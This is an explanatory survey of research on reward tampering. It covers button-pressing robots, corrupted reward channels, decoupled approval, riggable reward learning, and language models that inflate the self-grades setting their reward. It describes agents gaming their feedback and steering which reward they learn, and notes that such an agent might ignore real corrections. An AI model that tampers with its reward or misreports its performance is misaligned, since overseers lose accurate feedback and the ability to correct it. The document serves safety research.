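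B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward and every state the action might lead to.

Suppose the robot is certain that pressing the button will bring a reward of 1, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that people value a pressed button and an empty bin that highly. Because these probabilities differ, the robot may not press the button. It may bin a can if it thinks the chance of a reward of 1 and the chance that people value the result that highly are both 90%. With this rule, designers don't have to list which actions count as tampering.

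For the actions that remain, the value of an action a reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

where the sum covers the possible states and utility functions. The reported reward has dropped out, so the agent can't gain by changing it. In the chess example, losing is now worth −1/3, and the agent prefers a neutral position worth 0.

Everitt and Hutter also tested the rule in a toy model with 20 states, combining five situations with four settings of the reward sensor. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose the setting that reported the maximum reward of 3. For most parameter values, the agent restricted by the rule could choose only states in which the sensor worked properly.

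The rule requires B and C to agree whenever the sensor is working. Everitt and Hutter suggest calibrating them in a few states the designers know are safe, but leave open how to do this for realistic agents. If one of the candidate utility functions is "whatever the sensor reports", no reward can be evidence against it, and the same is true of Cohen's camera hypothesis.

They also assume that rewards become false only when the agent deliberately falsifies them. An accidental press would break that assumption. If the robot treated the resulting reward of 1 as accurate evidence, it would rule out every utility function that gives pressing a lower value. Its C for a reward of 1 would rise from 10% to 100%, matching B, and the rule would then permit a second press. This is an inference about how the rule would work over many steps, since their proof covers only one action and one reward.

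### Why the evidence needs another source

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), studied how much an agent can learn from rewards that may be false. In one example, a house robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower and receives the maximum reward. They prove that if any pattern of false rewards is possible, every agent's worst-case regret, measured in true reward, is at least half the worst possible. As far as the robot can tell, the shower reward and the reward for baking a cake could each be false.

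The problem is easier if some states are known to be trustworthy, only a limited number of the others can be corrupt, and the agent can never get trapped. Even then, an agent that tries to maximise true reward can do as badly as one that maximises the reward it observes. With 100 states, both can miss out on an average of 0.99 reward per step, out of a maximum of 1.

The agent that tries to maximize true reward fails because it learns about each state only while it is in that state. When it is in the shower, its only evidence about the shower comes from a sensor the shower has broken. The button poses the same problem, because pressing it produces the reward that is supposed to show whether pressing it was good.

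The researchers' remedy is decoupled feedback, which tells the agent about one state while it is in another. The agent might watch an expert, read stories about what people value, or receive a careful human evaluation of another situation. If a person on the far side of the room has told the robot that pressing the button is worth nothing, the robot has evidence that the reward for pressing it is wrong.

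### Judging one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, built this separation into the learning rule. A supervisor scores actions by how desirable they are overall, including their long-term consequences. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, k. Training then adjusts only the probability of k:

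θ ← θ + α d ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the learning rate and d is the score the agent receives, which its action may have corrupted.

Suppose the supervisor gives binning a score of 1 and pressing a score of 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the robot receives at that step. The robot bins 90% of the time and presses 10%. In ordinary training, it receives a score for the action it has just taken, so binning gets 1, pressing gets 10, and training favours pressing.

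With two independent samples, there is a 10% chance that the robot is pressing the button when the supervisor's score arrives, whichever action the supervisor is judging. This adds an average of 1 to both scores. Binning averages 2 and pressing averages 1, so binning still scores higher. The supervisor doesn't have to recognise that pressing the button is tampering.

A single accidental press can still produce a bad update if the supervisor is judging a press at the same step. But nine times out of ten, the supervisor is judging binning, so the inflated score strengthens binning instead, and on average the false 10 points cancel out.

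The increases cancel only because the button raises every score equally. If the robot could raise just the scores for pressing, training would favour pressing again. If a press replaced every score with the same number, the robot would learn nothing from those steps. The supervisor must also judge long-term consequences well, because the agent doesn't add up later rewards for itself.

In experiments in a three-dimensional simulation, standard agents learned to tamper with their feedback, while the decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did the task well. But the version based on Q-learning needs a correction, because the agent updates its estimates for some actions more often than for others. When Uesato and colleagues left out the correction, the agent converged on tampering.

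### Language models that grade themselves

A language model that grades its own work has the most direct control possible over its feedback. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence.

In one condition, the model graded its own answer, and that grade was its reward. In another, it also graded its answer, but its reward came from an external score. In a control condition, it gave no grade and was rewarded by the external score.

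When the grades set the reward, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control group. Mistral inflated its grades too, but still got about 75% of the arithmetic right.

The researchers measured inflation by subtracting a model's accuracy from the average grade it gave itself. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't, so separating the grade from the reward removed less than half of it. On arithmetic and film reviews, models whose grades didn't set the reward showed almost no inflation or graded themselves too low.

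The researchers attribute the remaining 0.55 to ordinary overconfidence, but some of it may come from the scoring method. They scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score well below 1. Training also changed the model's grading in both conditions, even when the grade wasn't used to calculate the reward, because it strengthened whatever grade had accompanied a well-scored answer.

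Both conditions used the same grading instructions, so the models couldn't have learned from the instructions that a high grade would earn reward. The models also had to give a grade every time, so ordinary sampling could produce a high one without any plan to exploit the shortcut. The experiment shows how quickly training strengthens such a shortcut, but not that knowing about it leads a model to try it.

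Separating reward from grades also required correct answers or reference summaries to score against. Designers often rely on a model's judgement because they have neither. The researchers add that a more capable model might inflate its grades even if the grades didn't affect its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

### Reward functions that an agent can't steer

An agent that learns its reward function by asking people can influence what it learns by choosing whom to ask. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues imagine a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker would bring a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother.

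They call a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can change which reward function it expects to end up with. Their stronger requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable, so that the reward function depends only on facts about the world. If μ is a possible world and h is what the agent has done and seen, the probability of a reward function R must have the form

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

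The agent can learn which world it is in, but nothing it does changes which reward function goes with that world.

Preventing rigging isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals (a win for white and a win for black), so that it is rewarded for losing, whichever colour it plays. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so by their definition the agent hasn't rigged the process. But it has made its task much easier, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

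Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a small grid. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoided asking either of them. This left its reward function undecided between the two careers, so it collected the banker's money and counted its reward as 4.9, though by the parents' standard the reward was −0.1. When the mother would say "banker", the same agent went to ask her, although it already knew her answer, because only hearing it would settle the reward function.

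Their solution is to define the reward function by what would have happened under a fixed default behaviour. For example, the designers could tell the robot to follow the instructions that a person would have left in an envelope if nobody had switched the robot on. The robot could write its own instructions or press the reward button, but neither would change what the person would have written. In the career example, the default was to ask the mother, and an agent whose reward function used this default earned 0.9 when both parents would say "doctor".

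The robot has to work out what the person would have written, and designers have to define the imagined situation precisely. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it is running will be riggable, so designers have to get much of the design right in advance. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent might ignore a real correction if the person wouldn't have made it in the imagined situation. It might also look for information in harmful ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

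### Exploring only where a mentor has gone

The pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, which won't test a button that might be dead, picks

π* = argmax min V(ν, π)

where the minimum is over the world models ν that it still finds plausible.

The same caution makes it miss useful discoveries. Suppose someone has installed a chute that could raise the reward for honest work from 0.6 to 0.8 per step. The robot thinks there is a 90% chance that it works and a 10% chance that it is blocked, in which case trying it wastes one step. With 100 steps left, an ordinary planner expects

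0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 59.4 = 77.94

from trying the chute, compared with 60 from ignoring it. If the pessimistic robot considers a 10% chance plausible enough to count, it looks only at the 59.4 and never tries the chute. Its caution costs it almost 18 on average, and the rule can't distinguish the chute from the button.

A trusted mentor can recover some of that loss. If the mentor takes over the controls and uses the chute successfully, the robot no longer treats a blocked chute as plausible and starts using the chute itself. But the robot then depends on the mentor to think of new methods and to avoid demonstrating shortcuts.

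Pessimism also offers little protection once the robot is sure that the button works. If it bumps into the button and receives a reward of 1, every model in which the button does not work becomes implausible. The remaining models predict a total reward over the next 99 steps of 99 from pressing and 59.4 from binning, so the robot presses. It would avoid the button only if some plausible model also predicted a serious penalty for pressing it, such as being switched off.

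### Which protections survive an accident

These designs differ in whether a robot that knows about the button would choose to press it, and in what happens after an accidental press. None of them stops the robot's arm from swinging into the button by accident. The last column is partly an inference, since several of the proofs don't cover accidental presses.

| Design | Exploratory trial | Planned trial | After one accidental press |
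|---|---|---|---|
| Score futures with the present function | No reason to test the button for reward | Prevented if the function doesn't count reward | Protection holds unless the press changes the function |
| Value reinforcement learning | Ruled out while expected reward and believed worth differ | Ruled out on the same condition | Protection may fail, because the reward looks like honest evidence |
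| Decoupled approval | Still possible | Training doesn't favour it if a press raises all scores equally | Protection holds on average |
| Reward function fixed by a default | No reason to test, because a press can't change the function | Prevented if the agent works out the function correctly | Protection holds |
| Pessimism with a mentor | Prevented while a plausible model predicts a loss | Not prevented once the agent is sure of the reward | Protection fails, because the press removes the doubt |

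The protection tends to last when the reward from a press doesn't affect what the robot values. But then the robot also can't use ordinary rewards to correct mistakes in what it values. Someone has to correct them another way, which the robot must neither block nor control.

Most of the designs also require an agent that ranks predicted futures with an explicit function. A language model trained with GRPO has no such function for engineers to replace. Decoupled approval is easier to adapt, because it changes which action a policy-gradient update strengthens. But with a language model, the supervisor would have to judge a second response that the model hadn't carried out. For a long programming task, that would mean either predicting, without running the code, whether it would work, or running it somewhere the first response couldn't reach.
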